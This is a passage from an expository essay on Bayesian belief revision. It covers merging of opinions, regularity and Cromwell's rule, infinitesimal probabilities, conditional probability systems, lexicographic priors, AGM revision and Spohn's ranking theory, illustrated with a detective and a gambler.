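QuantEcon's proof uses the ratio Zₙ, which is the probability of the first n observations under Q divided by their probability under P. Absolute continuity ensures that this ratio converges to a finite limit Z, which is positive with Q-probability 1. The disagreement remaining after n observations equals the expected value of |Z − Zₙ| under P, given those observations, divided by 2Zₙ. More observations leave less uncertainty about Z, so the numerator shrinks to zero while the denominator does not.

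The theorem doesn't specify how fast opinions merge, and merging can be slow. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic who initially gives heads a probability of 1/9 and an optimist who gives it 8/9, each with a smooth prior over all possible chances. Their disagreement started at 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 80 sequences of tosses, each with a chance of heads drawn from the sceptic's prior, it averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. It shrank most slowly when the chance of heads was below 0.004, which the optimist had thought extremely improbable.

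### Bets that both sides are sure to win

The economists Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, gave a different proof of the theorem to show how much it assumes. Suppose Paula is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 and Quentin is certain that it is 0.6. Paula agrees to pay Quentin £9 for each head, and he agrees to pay her £11 for each tail. Paula expects to win 0.5 × £11 − 0.5 × £9, which is £1 a toss. Quentin expects to win 0.6 × £9 − 0.4 × £11, which is also £1 a toss. By the law of large numbers, each is certain that their own average winnings will tend to £1 a toss. Quentin therefore gives probability 1 to his average winnings tending to £1, while Paula gives it probability 0, so absolute continuity fails.

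The general proof works the same way. If Quentin thinks that his and Paula's opinions may never merge, then he gives positive probability to their disagreeing, again and again, by more than some fixed amount ε about an event that a finite number of observations will settle. Each time, they can make a bet from which each expects to gain £1, with no more than £2/ε at stake, and settle it before making the next. Quentin is certain that if the disagreements never end, he will win on average, while Paula is certain that in that case he will lose on average. He therefore gives positive probability to something she has ruled out, namely that the disagreements never end and he wins on average.

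Miller and Sanchirico conclude that absolute continuity is a much stronger assumption than it looks. With only a few possible states, it seems to exclude only dogmatists. But over infinite sequences, Quentin's prior can be absolutely continuous with respect to Paula's only if, whenever she is sure beforehand of a statistic's long-run value, he is sure of the same value. Paula is certain that exactly half of all tosses will land heads in the long run, even though her prior sounds as open-minded as a prior could be, since it gives all sequences of any given length the same probability.

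Economists noticed the theorem because Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used it in 1993 to explain how players in a repeated game might learn to predict each other. Each player starts with beliefs about how the others will play and conditions on what they do. If no player's beliefs rule out anything the actual strategies might produce, their forecasts eventually become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

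Kalai and Lehrer supported this assumption with a stronger one, that each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth": her prior is a weighted average of the true probabilities and some others, with a positive weight a on the true ones. An event's true probability can then never exceed 1/a times the probability she gives it, so the true probabilities are *uniformly* absolutely continuous with respect to hers. Miller and Sanchirico object that this requires her to know a great deal about her opponents before the first move, because there are uncountably many possible strategies and she can give positive weight to only countably many. John Nachbar showed that the best responses to strategies on a list need not be on it, so the players cannot easily agree on a countable list in advance either.

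Nielsen and Rush Stewart worked out what happens when absolute continuity holds only in part. Suppose Paula is still certain that the coin is fair, but Quentin now gives probability 0.7 to its being fair and 0.3 to a chance of 0.6. Paula is certain that their opinions will merge. Quentin gives probability 0.7 to merging and 0.3 to their moving as far apart as possible, because if the chance is 0.6, he will become sure of it while she stays certain that the coin is fair. Nielsen and Stewart proved that, for any two priors, merging and moving as far apart as possible are the only outcomes to which either person can give positive probability, as long as neither rules out any finite run of evidence that the other thinks possible.

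Nielsen and Stewart also deny that rationality requires absolute continuity between people. They ask whose prior everyone else's would have to be absolutely continuous with respect to. The arguments for the constraint don't identify such a person, since they are about how a person's posteriors should fit her own prior. Earman suggested that shared decisions about what to rule out might help define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would make it true by definition that scientists in a community agree about what is possible, when the question was whether they do.

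### Cromwell's rule

The obvious way to avoid the gambler's mistake is never to rule out anything possible. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this *Cromwell's rule*, after a letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley advised leaving a little probability, such as one in a million, even for the moon's being made of green cheese. Someone who gave it none would stay unconvinced even if a crowd of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese. He exempted statements that are logically true or false.

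Philosophers use *regularity* for the requirement that only the empty event gets probability zero. A regular prior satisfies absolute continuity trivially, because it rules out nothing that could later become possible. If everyone could always have regular priors, there would be no need to relax absolute continuity.

In 1955, Abner Shimony and John Kemeny argued for regularity from *strict coherence*, which means being safe from weak Dutch books as well as from sure losses. The detective is not strictly coherent, because she will give away a £1 ticket on Drew's guilt, and doing so might lose her money but cannot win her any. To be safe from all such bets, she must give every possible event a positive probability.

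Earman thinks this argument is much weaker than the one from sure losses. The detective is certain that she won't have to pay, so in her view the ticket costs her nothing. A sure loss shows that someone accepts each bet in a set but would prefer to make none of them, and a weak book reveals no such conflict. This seems right. The gambler's case gives a better reason for regularity than the bookmaker's does, because her zero limits what she can learn, whether or not she bets.

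David Lewis gave another argument from learning. A person might learn any non-empty event. When she learns one, she should condition on it, and she can do so only if it had positive probability. So every non-empty event should have positive probability. Pruss (2021) rejects the first premise. People can have as evidence that a multimeter seems to show 3.1 volts, but not the whole of relativity theory, because nobody simply observes that it is true. The difficulty of conditioning on null events is therefore no reason to give relativity a positive prior.

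This answers Lewis but does not help the gambler. She needed to raise the probability that the coin's chance is 0.8 by conditioning on other things, and she can want evidence for that hypothesis even if the hypothesis itself could never be evidence.

### Too many possibilities

If there are uncountably many mutually exclusive possibilities, such as the possible heights of the water in the tank, a real-valued prior must give zero probability to all but countably many of them, so it cannot be regular. Earman counts this as the most pressing objection to requiring regularity, since what a person ought to do must be something she can do.

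Skyrms and Lewis proposed allowing *infinitesimal* probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. These numbers belong to the *hyperreals*, an extension of the real numbers that the logician Abraham Robinson made rigorous in the 1960s. In 1969, Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg showed how to give every point between 0 and 1 the same infinitesimal probability while keeping the probability of every interval within an infinitesimal of its length.

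With such a prior, the engineer could condition on any exact reading. If she learned only that the water stood at exactly 0.3 or exactly 0.4, she would give each height a probability of ε/2ε, or one half, where ε is each height's infinitesimal prior probability. With priors of zero, the standard formula would have given 0/0. An exact reading of 0.4 would raise that height's probability from ε to 1, which satisfies the constraint.

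Giving 0.8 an infinitesimal probability instead of zero would not have helped the gambler. No toss can multiply the odds on 0.8 against either of her other hypotheses by more than 1.6, so after n tosses those odds are at most 1.6ⁿ times what they were. An infinitesimal multiplied by any finite number is still infinitesimal, so she would have kept giving 0.8 less than one chance in a billion, however many tosses she saw. Infinitesimals help with evidence that is itself infinitely improbable, but with ordinary data they have the same effect as zeros.

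Nielsen gives an argument for a stronger requirement that infinitesimals cannot meet. Suppose someone's prior gives each whole number n from 1 upwards probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is regular. She then learns that the number is more than 1, then more than 2, and so on. Her probability that it is even switches between 2/3 and 1/3 at every step and never settles. No number makes all these reports true, but she could receive any finite list of them. Nielsen proved that beliefs are guaranteed to settle only if the prior probability of the total evidence stays above some positive real number as the evidence accumulates. To have this guarantee for every possible stream of evidence, the prior can cover only finitely many states. Nielsen presents this as a problem for Bayesians who hope that convergence will make their theory objective, but it is at least as good a reason to give up the guarantee.

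### Pruss and Hofweber

Hájek predicted an arms race over whether infinitesimals can make every prior regular: opponents of regularity would keep finding larger sets of possibilities, and defenders would keep finding larger systems of numbers. Pruss proved in 2013 that every such system is too small for some set of states. Hofweber replied in *Cardinality Arguments* (2014) that we can choose the system to suit the set of states, and showed that suitable hyperreals always exist.

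Mancosu and Massas (2023), in *Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory*, determined how many probability values a regular prior needs when every set of states must have a probability. Under a regular prior, a set is always more probable than any smaller set inside it, because the part left over has positive probability. With three suspects, the sequence "nobody", "Green", "Green or Hall", "Green, Hall or Irwin" therefore needs four different values. A theorem implicit in a 1904 paper by Ernst Zermelo extends this to infinite sets. If we assign a member of some set X to every subset of X, then some subset gets the same member as a smaller subset inside it. A regular prior therefore needs more probability values than there are states. Assuming the generalised continuum hypothesis, a standard hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets, Mancosu and Massas proved that for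 any infinite size larger than the set of states, some system of hyperreals of that size can supply the values.

Both sides were therefore right about the mathematics. Every set of possibilities has a regular prior, but no single system of numbers works for all sets. Hofweber's reply answers the objection that regularity is impossible, but a person who follows it may have to change her number system whenever she considers a larger set of possibilities.

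### What infinitesimals cost

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that some possible events should have probability zero even if we allow infinitesimals. Let x be the probability that a fair coin tossed forever lands heads every time. The first toss lands heads with probability 1/2, so x is half the probability that every toss from the second onwards lands heads. But the tosses from the second onwards seem to differ from the full sequence only in starting one toss later, so the probability that they all land heads should also be x. Then x = x/2, so x = 0.

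Defenders of regularity reply that the two events are not exactly alike, or that they can be alike and still differ in probability. Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, defends Williamson's argument and related ones against these objections. A similar problem arises for a single spin of a pointer. Suppose we mark the points at 0, 1, 2, 3, … radians around the dial, which are all different because π is irrational. Turning the dial by one radian moves the marks to 1, 2, 3, …, which are the same points without the first. A regular prior must give the second set a lower probability, even if every direction seems equally likely. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) notes that some criticisms of this kind rest on supposed physical principles. Even if the criticisms are sound, the probabilities differ only by an infinitesimal.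 This should worry someone who wants her probabilities to respect every symmetry, but it makes no practical difference to anyone betting on the pointer.

Another difficulty does make a practical difference. In an example that goes back to Dubins, someone tosses a fair coin and then announces a whole number. After heads, the number is n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. After tails, it comes from a lottery in which every whole number has the same infinitesimal probability. A listener who conditions on the number will become all but certain of heads, whatever the number is, because 2⁻ⁿ is infinitely larger than any infinitesimal. She knows this before the toss, when she still gives heads a probability of one half. A bookmaker can therefore buy a £1 ticket on heads from her for 50p and sell it back to her for almost £1, whichever number comes up.

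Pruss used this example against infinitesimals. *Repelling a Prussian charge with a solution to a paradox of Dubins* replies that his argument relies on conditioning, and that conditioning is not the right rule in such examples. That may be a good defence of infinitesimal probabilities, but it weakens the case for them, because Lewis avoided zeros so that a person could condition on whatever she learned.

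Easwaran, in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, thinks the proposal rests on mistakes. One is what he calls the "numerical fallacy", the assumption that a theory distinguishes two things only if it gives them different numbers. Ordinary probability theory gives zero both to the empty event and to a height of exactly 0.4, but it still distinguishes them, because only the second contains a state. *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* offers a new argument for a weak version of regularity that concerns comparisons of likelihood instead of numbers. Someone could hold that an exact height is more likely than a contradiction without saying how much more.

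Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, suggests that scientists don't need full regularity. Pruss argues that infinite sequences of tosses and perfectly continuous spinners do not come up in scientific practice, and that a classical prior can preserve "enough" regularity in the cases that do. For the coin, this might mean that a statistician who takes exact fairness seriously gives it probability 1/2 and spreads the other half smoothly over all the other chances. Nearly every exact chance still has probability zero, but she can come to believe that the coin is fair, and if its chance is really 0.8, her forecasts will approach that value. This is a sensible compromise, though it depends on her judging correctly which exact hypotheses deserve positive probability.

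### Losing regularity

Even a regular prior stops being regular after a single update by conditioning. If the detective had given Drew a small probability and then conditioned on the thief's being left-handed, the probabilities of both Clark and Drew would have dropped to zero. Hájek concludes that regularity conflicts with conditioning, and Earman calls regularity "ephemeral" for this reason. Infinitesimal probabilities do not prevent this, because conditioning sets the probability of everything incompatible with the evidence to zero.

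Earman argues that if a prior is rational and conditioning is a rational way to change it, then the posterior should be rational too, so regularity cannot be a requirement on rational probabilities in general. Its defenders could require it only at the start, or they could tell the detective to restore it after each update by giving a little probability back to everything she has ruled out. But regularity doesn't determine how much she should give to Clark and how much to Drew.

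Easwaran (2014) points out that the conflict disappears if conditioning also changes what counts as possible. Once the detective learns that the thief is left-handed, she no longer counts a right-handed thief as possible, so regularity no longer requires her to give one a positive probability. This preserves regularity but does not protect her from error. When the laboratory admits that it examined the wrong glove, having removed Clark from the possibilities leaves her no better off than having given him probability zero.

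When there are finitely many states, losing regularity is dangerous only if the evidence may be false. A regular prior gives the true state positive probability, and true evidence never rules that state out, so a person who starts with such a prior and learns only truths will never give zero to anything that is in fact the case. Earman adds that the evidence sometimes calls for a zero. Once a physicist has found an electron's spin to be up along some axis, quantum mechanics gives zero chance that an immediate second measurement along the same axis will find it down. If her probabilities should match the chances, she ought to give that result zero.

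### Never becoming certain

One way to deal with fallible evidence is never to treat it as certain. Suppose every experience gives the cells of a partition new probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and the person follows Jeffrey's rule. The rule then multiplies every state's probability by a positive factor, so her probabilities stay regular.

Earman agrees that a theory of learning should allow for uncertain evidence but thinks it self-serving to require that evidence be uncertain. He mockingly advises the would-be Bayesian to make her observations "by dim, flickering candle light". She could instead maintain that nobody is ever entirely certain of what she observes, even in the best conditions, but Earman says that this needs an argument. That argument should not rest on regularity. Easwaran notes that some philosophers use regularity to argue for Jeffrey's rule over conditioning, but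 a defender of regularity who relies on uncertain learning would be arguing in a circle if she did the same.

The detective can allow for error more simply, without doubting everything. She can condition on the laboratory's having *reported* a left-handed thief, much as Pruss takes the evidence to be that the multimeter seems to show 3.1 volts. Suppose she thinks the laboratory gets handedness wrong 5 per cent of the time. The prior probability of a left-handed thief and a correct report was 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76, and that of a right-handed thief and a mistaken report was 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01. After the report, Clark's probability is therefore 0.01/0.77, or about 1.3 per cent. If the laboratory withdraws its findings, she can raise Clark's probability again by ordinary conditioning.

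She is still certain that the laboratory made the report, and she could be wrong about that too if she misread the letter. But mistakes of that kind are rarer and easier to check. This seems a better policy than never being certain of anything. As the gambler's table shows, leaving a small probability on a hypothesis that may later turn out to be true also does very little harm.

Both policies protect only hypotheses that started with some probability, so they do nothing for Drew, who started at zero. To protect everyone like Drew, the detective would have to give every coherent hypothesis a positive probability, a rule known as regularity. Greco (2025) objects in *Humility and Complexity* that only an ideal, logically omniscient reasoner could manage this. An ordinary person cannot always tell which hypotheses are coherent, so she cannot follow a rule that depends on the difference. This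 objection does not depend on infinite sets. If humility includes recognising the limits of one's own reasoning, a humble person should expect to fall short of regularity, even though philosophers often recommend it as a form of open-mindedness.

Regularity also doesn't help someone who has already assigned a zero. If Drew's alibi collapses, it is too late to have started with a regular prior, and starting again would still require deciding how much probability to give him. Earman concludes that Bayesians should stop trying to avoid the problem and work out how a person should revise her beliefs when something she gave probability zero turns out to be true.

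## Can beliefs after an "impossible" event be fixed in advance?

The simplest way to meet Earman's challenge is to let a person adopt any beliefs that fit the evidence when that evidence is null, and to keep Bayes' rule otherwise. But this freedom can produce beliefs that violate Bayes' rule even where the rule should apply. Piermont shows this with three states whose probabilities go from (0, 1/3, 2/3) to (1, 0, 0) and then to (0, 2/3, 1/3).

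Suppose an inspector is investigating a forged will. She rules out the nephew, who was abroad, and gives the cook probability 1/3 and the lawyer 2/3. A handwriting expert then convinces her that it was the nephew, so she gives him probability 1. Later the passport office convinces her that he was abroad, so she returns him to zero, but now gives the cook 2/3 and the lawyer 1/3. Each piece of evidence had probability zero when it arrived, so Bayes' rule never applied. Yet all she has learned in the end is that the nephew is innocent, which she was sure of at the start, so she has no reason to swap the probabilities of the other two. If she had started out certain that it was the lawyer, the same two changes of mind could have left the cook at 1/2. That would break absolute continuity, even though her final evidence had probability 1 at the start.

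Piermont proved that this cannot happen if each piece of evidence has positive probability when it arrives. Any later beliefs in the sequence then follow from any earlier ones by Bayes' rule. To get a similar guarantee for evidence that had probability zero, we have to tie a person's beliefs after one such surprise to her beliefs after others, usually by fixing them all in advance.

### Conditional probability without the ratio

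According to Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti were the first to treat conditional probability formally as the basic notion, in the 1930s. On this approach, a person does not calculate P(A | E) from her prior. She has a value for it from the start, even if E is null. Earman gives three conditions for a *full conditional probability*, which covers every non-empty event E:

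1. For each E, the numbers P(A | E) obey the ordinary rules of probability.
2. P(E | E) = 1.
3. If A is part of F, and F is a non-empty part of G, then P(A | G) = P(A | F) × P(F | G).

Her prior for A is the probability of A given the event that contains every state. If G is that event and F has positive probability, the third condition is the ratio formula. If F is null, the condition becomes 0 = P(A | F) × 0, which allows P(A | F) to take any value. But G can also be a smaller event. Suppose F and G are both null beforehand, but F would have positive probability if she learned G. Then her beliefs given F must follow from her beliefs given G by Bayes' rule. So her choice of what to believe after one piece of null evidence also determines what she must believe after many narrower ones.

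*Popper functions* are slightly more general, because they may leave probabilities undefined given some non-empty events. In economics, Roger Myerson introduced the same idea in 1986 under the name *conditional probability system*. With finitely many states, his conditions are the three above.

The second condition makes it impossible to obey the constraint after null evidence, since E has probability zero before she learns it and 1 afterwards. A person could obey the constraint by ignoring such evidence, but that would violate the second condition. Brandenburger and Dekel describe people who give two states probability 1/2 each and a third state zero, and who keep these numbers when they learn that the third state is the true one. Such people would be certain that they were in a state where they would have received different news. This seems a worse fault than raising a probability from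 zero.

### A ranked list of priors

Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, describe a person with a ranked list of priors. When evidence arrives, she updates the first prior on the list that gives it positive probability, by conditioning on the evidence. She therefore follows Bayes' rule whenever her original prior allows it. Catonini and Lanzani's stricter betting test led to the same kind of list.

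Suppose the detective's suspects also include the housekeeper, Foster, who is left-handed and was in hospital on the night of the theft. The detective's first prior still gives Adams 0.6, Brown 0.2 and Clark 0.2. Her second prior, for use only if those three turn out innocent, gives Drew 0.75 and Foster 0.25, because she thinks a hospital record is harder to fake than Drew's alibi.

| What she learns about the thief | Suspects left | Prior she uses | New probabilities |
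|---|---|---|---|
| Left-handed | Adams, Brown, Foster | first | Adams 0.75, Brown 0.25, Foster 0 |
| Right-handed | Clark, Drew | first | Clark 1, Drew 0 |
| Not Adams, Brown or Clark | Drew, Foster | second | Drew 0.75, Foster 0.25 |
| Left-handed, and not Adams or Brown | Foster | second | Foster 1 |

The second row shows how strict the ranking is. Even if the first prior had given Clark only one chance in a billion, she would become certain of Clark's guilt on learning that the thief was right-handed, and Drew's probability would stay at zero. The list suits someone who thinks an alibi is less likely to fail than anything her first prior allows is to happen.

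Dominiak and colleagues proved that, for a finite set of states, ranked lists and conditional probability systems produce the same rules for updating. A list always satisfies the three conditions. To recover a list from a conditional probability system, we take the prior as the first entry. The second entry is what the person would believe if she learned only that the true state was one her prior had ruled out. If some states have zero probability in both entries, we repeat the step for those states until every state has a positive probability somewhere on the list.

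Their own example shows what the third condition excludes. A coin might land on a face, on one of two edges, or on one of two marked spots on the floor. If a person learns that it did not land on a face, she gives the thicker edge 7/8, the thinner edge 1/8 and the spots zero. Suppose she then learns that it did not land on the thicker edge either. She should now be certain of the thinner edge, because it was possible a moment ago and the spots were not. Someone who switched to the spots would break the third condition. (Ortoleva's model of how people replace their priors allows this switch.)

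A list also gives Jeffrey's rule the probabilities conditional on null events that it lacked. If a rumour leads the detective to give "Drew or Foster" a probability of 0.2, she divides this in the ratio three to one, giving Drew 0.15 and Foster 0.05. She divides the remaining 0.8 among Adams, Brown and Clark in their old proportions, giving them 0.48, 0.16 and 0.16. Earman, who calls this combination of Jeffrey and Popper an "unholy matrimony", points out that the next update will usually need a new set of conditional probabilities. The detective won't need one here, because every suspect now has a positive probability and the ratio formula covers everything she might learn about them.

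### Choices before any surprise

So far, the second prior has mattered only when the first one fails. In 1991, Lawrence Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel proposed a different use for a list of priors, which they called a *lexicographic probability system*. A person compares two options by their expected value under her first prior. If they tie, she compares them under the second, and so on, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second.

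With a conditional probability system, the detective will still give away a ticket that pays £1 if Drew is guilty. With a lexicographic system, she won't give it away, because her second prior breaks the tie in favour of keeping it, but she will sell it for a penny, because the ticket is worth nothing under her first prior. Drew's guilt is then not null in Savage's sense, because it affects some of her choices. If her priors together cover every state, no possible event is null. Dominiak and colleagues treat lexicographic systems as fundamentally different for this reason, and because the resulting preferences do not maximise ordinary expected utility.

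We can also describe the same list in a third way, using infinitesimals. Let ε be a positive infinitesimal, and suppose the first prior has weight 1 − ε and the second has weight ε. Drew's probability is then 0.75ε and Foster's is 0.25ε. If the detective learns that it was one of them, ordinary conditioning gives Drew 0.75ε/ε, or 0.75, as the list did, and obeys the constraint. So on a finite set of states, whether she breaks the constraint after a surprise can depend on which numbers we use to describe her beliefs.

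Halpern warns against treating the three models as interchangeable, partly because the priors in a lexicographic system may overlap. Suppose a person's first prior gives each of two states probability 1/2, and her second gives all its probability to the first state. She prefers a £1 prize if the first state holds to a £1 prize if the second does, but any increase in the second prize reverses her preference. No conditional probability system produces these preferences. The translation works only if we restrict the overlap, which on a finite set of states means we can take the priors to have no states in common.

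The translation can also fail when there are infinitely many states. In an example that Halpern credits to Robert Stalnaker, someone has to guess a whole number. If she learns that the number is in some finite set, she thinks every number in the set is equally likely. If she learns only that it is outside some finite set, she gives every particular number probability zero. Her conditional probabilities satisfy the three conditions, but they don't come from any list of priors. Some prior on the list would have to give every whole number the same positive probability, and enough of these would add up to more than 1. Wolfgang Spohn proved in 1986 that this problem doesn't arise if all the probabilities are *countably additive*, meaning that the probability that one of a countable infinity of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. The exact gauge needs a list of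 this kind with infinitely many entries, since every exact height is null.

Halpern also warns that the third condition can allow conflicting beliefs when a person fixes her beliefs for only some of the things she might learn. Suppose there are four possible states. If she learned that the true state was 1 or 3, she would think 3 twice as likely as 1. If she learned that it was 2 or 4, she would think 2 twice as likely as 4. If she learned that it was 1 or 2, or that it was 3 or 4, she would think the two states equally likely. These beliefs conflict. State 2 is twice as likely as 4, 4 is as likely as 3, and 3 is twice as likely as 1, so 2 should be four times as likely as 1, but she thinks them equally likely. The third condition allows this because none of these pairs is contained in another. It would rule the conflict out if she also had to fix her beliefs before learning anything.

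### Giving up a full belief

Logicians and computer scientists faced a similar problem with beliefs that do not come in degrees. Their standard theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It starts with the set of propositions a person believes, including everything that follows from them. She revises this set to include new information, and the result must be consistent unless the information contradicts itself. If the information is compatible with her old beliefs, she keeps them all and adds whatever follows from them and the new information together. Otherwise, she must give up some of her old beliefs.

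*Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) describes the usual way to decide which beliefs to give up. The person orders all the states by how plausible she finds them, which gives her a ranked list of priors without the numbers. After accepting some information, she believes whatever is true in all the most plausible states that fit it. If the detective puts Adams, Brown and Clark on the top level and Drew and Foster on the next, she begins by believing that one of the first three did it. If she then learns that all three are innocent, she believes instead that it was Drew or Foster.

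Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos (2025) proved in *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* that updating a full conditional probability satisfies all the AGM axioms. They also studied a wider class of models, in which a person need not have exact probabilities and the two axioms about compatible information can fail, because learning something she had thought possible may leave her opinions less precise.

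Ordinary conditioning cannot do what AGM requires, since it never takes a probability down from 1. Hansson shows that two changes are enough to join the theories. The first is to count a proposition as fully believed if its probability is 1 or falls short of 1 only by an infinitesimal. The second is to leave an infinitesimal probability δ on whatever the person gives up, so that on accepting E she moves to

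Q(A) = (1 − δ) × P(A | E) + δ × P(A | not E).

This is Jeffrey's rule with one cell given probability δ. When the detective accepts that the thief is left-handed, Clark's probability drops to δ instead of zero. If the laboratory then tells her that the thief is right-handed, she can apply the formula again, and Clark's probability rises to within an infinitesimal of 1. Hansson calls these small probabilities memories of beliefs the person has given up, and does not suggest that people have infinitesimal degrees of belief. Full beliefs change almost exactly as AGM requires. The main exception is that a person who receives a contradiction ignores it, whereas in AGM she comes to believe everything.

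The formula makes Clark a suspect again, but Drew needs an infinitesimal probability at the start. If Drew starts at exactly zero, Hansson's rule leaves the detective's beliefs unchanged when she hears that it was Drew. The constraint still holds, and full belief can be reversed only because it no longer requires the alternative to have probability zero.

Another way to join the theories would be to count anything sufficiently probable as believed. But in a large lottery, a person would then believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that all of them will. Hannes Leitgeb avoids this by requiring that a belief stay probable under new information compatible with it. However, Mierzewski explains in *Probabilistic Stability* (2018) that Leitgeb's rule falls under an impossibility theorem of Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly. For any reasonable rule that turns probabilities into beliefs,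 conditioning and then reading off the beliefs will sometimes give a different result from reading off the beliefs and then revising them by AGM. Mierzewski also showed that raising the threshold for belief does not generally restore agreement. This approach does not help with null evidence either, since in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025), which uses Leitgeb's rule, every proposition counts as believed after such evidence.

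### The second surprise

Earman objects that a full conditional probability stops being full after an update, just as a regular prior stops being regular. Once the detective has learned E, her instructions for responding to new evidence are her original probabilities given both E and that evidence. If the new evidence contradicts E, no possibility fits both, so she has no instructions.

This gap is real but narrower than Earman suggests. If the detective learns that the thief is left-handed, and then that the thief is neither Adams nor Brown, the second piece of evidence has probability zero when it arrives. Her original instructions still cover it, and by following them she concludes that the thief is Foster. The instructions cover any number of surprises, unless the evidence conflicts, as it did for the inspector with the forged will and for the detective when the laboratory admitted examining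 the wrong glove.

AGM has the same gap. In *Ordinal Conditional Functions* (1988), Spohn pointed out that a plausibility ordering determines what a person should believe after new information but does not determine her new ordering, so she has no guidance the next time she learns something surprising. Spohn credits William Harper with noticing the corresponding problem for Popper functions in 1976. The requirement that an update return the same kind of state it started from later became known as *categorical matching*.

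Spohn considered two simple ways of supplying a new ordering, which *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) calls lexicographic and natural revision. Lexicographic revision moves every state that fits the information above every state that does not. Natural revision moves only the most plausible states that fit to the top. The table shows the detective's new ordering after she hears that the thief is left-handed, and what she will believe if she then learns that Adams and Brown are innocent.

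| Policy | New ordering, most plausible first | If Adams and Brown are innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | Adams and Brown; Foster; Clark; Drew | It was Foster |
| Natural | Adams and Brown; Clark; Drew and Foster | It was Clark |

With the lexicographic policy, she trusts the laboratory over the hospital record, while with the natural policy she gives up the laboratory's finding at the first difficulty. Either could be right, depending on the laboratory's reliability, which an ordering cannot represent. Spohn also objected that neither policy lets her undo a change. If she had originally thought Foster less plausible than Clark and more plausible than Drew, the lexicographic policy would have led to the same new ordering, so she cannot work out her original ordering from the new one. With either policy, the order in which she receives two pieces of information can affect the result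 even when they do not conflict.

### Keeping the distances

Spohn's solution was to record how far apart the levels are. A *ranking function* gives each state a whole number, its rank, which measures how firmly the person disbelieves it. At least one state has rank 0. An event's rank is the lowest rank of any state in it. The person believes something if its negation has a rank above 0.

*Belief Revision II* (2013) sets out the updating rule, which is the counterpart of Jeffrey's rule. The person divides the states into cells and gives each cell a new rank, with at least one cell at 0. She then raises or lowers the ranks of all the states in a cell by the same amount, so the differences between them do not change. Suppose the detective gives Drew and Foster rank 3 and the others rank 0. After the laboratory's report, she keeps the left-handed suspects' ranks the same and raises the right-handed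 suspects' ranks by a number that reflects how much she trusts the laboratory.

| | Adams | Brown | Clark | Drew | Foster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the report** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **After a report she trusts to degree 2** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| **After a report she trusts to degree 4** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| **After the laboratory withdraws either report** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

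If Adams and Brown turn out to be innocent, she will suspect Clark after the less trusted report and Foster after the more trusted one. If the laboratory withdraws its report, she moves the right-handed suspects back down and recovers her original ranks. If each piece of evidence adds a fixed number to the ranks of the states it counts against, the order of the evidence makes no difference. In *Ranking Theory*, Huber presents repeated revision as the main reason for adopting the theory.

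Ranks alone do not show that Adams is more likely than Brown, but we can add probabilities by multiplying the probability of each state of rank n by εⁿ, where ε is infinitely small. Drew's probability then starts at about 0.75ε³ and Foster's at about 0.25ε³. Suppose the laboratory has a chance of ε² of reporting the wrong hand. If the detective conditions on a report of "left", Clark's and Drew's probabilities are multiplied by about ε², and the result matches the row for a report she trusts to degree 2. Adams is still three times as likely as Brown. The detective is following her earlier policy of conditioning on the report, but the chance of error is now infinitely small, so she can fully believe the laboratory and still change her mind.

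This answers Earman's first complaint, because each update leaves the agent with complete instructions for the next. But it works only if she never gives a state an infinite rank, which ranking theory allows, because the updating rule requires a cell with infinite rank to keep it. Anything she disbelieves infinitely firmly therefore stays ruled out. So does everything incompatible with her evidence, if she accepts the evidence so firmly that those possibilities get an infinite rank.

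### Which instructions?

Earman also complains that nothing determines which conditional probability a person should choose. The detective's second prior could have given Drew 0.25 and Foster 0.75, or anything else, and still satisfied all three conditions. To Earman, advising her to choose some full conditional probability amounts to advising her to choose some way of revising her beliefs, which she already knew she had to do.

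Ranking theory does not settle this question. Spohn wrote in 1988 that every attempt to state objective principles for rearranging beliefs after a contradiction had failed, and he set out to describe the structure of such changes without saying which ones are right. Matthias Hild and Spohn later proved that we can recover a person's ranks, up to the choice of unit, from how she would give up her beliefs one after another. Her ranks are therefore not an arbitrary description of her, but she could have had different ones without being inconsistent.

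Spohn explains in *Isaac Levi's Potentially Surprising Epistemological Picture* that, for Levi, what a person fully believes is certain for her yet open to correction, and the possibilities she excludes have no probability at all, not even zero. Levi does offer a principle for giving up a certainty, which is to lose as little valuable information as possible. But he found that the most obvious measure of this loss gave bad results and replaced it with a more complicated one. The detective would also still have to judge how much each piece of information was worth to her.

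Some surprising events determine the new beliefs without any extra principle. If only one suspect fits the evidence, for example, the second condition determines what to believe. Earman gives a more interesting case from quantum mechanics, where a measurement can show that a particle is in a particular quantum state. Given mild assumptions, this fixes the probabilities of all further measurements, even if the physicist had given that result probability zero. Earman admits that such cases are special.

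Choosing a second prior is usually as subjective as choosing a first, and the choice is harder to correct with shared evidence. Two detectives may have the same first prior, while one's second prior favours Drew and the other's favours Foster. They will agree about every ordinary piece of evidence and then disagree sharply once Adams, Brown and Clark turn out to be innocent. The merging theorem does not rule this out, because it guarantees agreement only with probability 1, and both detectives gave probability zero to all three being innocent.

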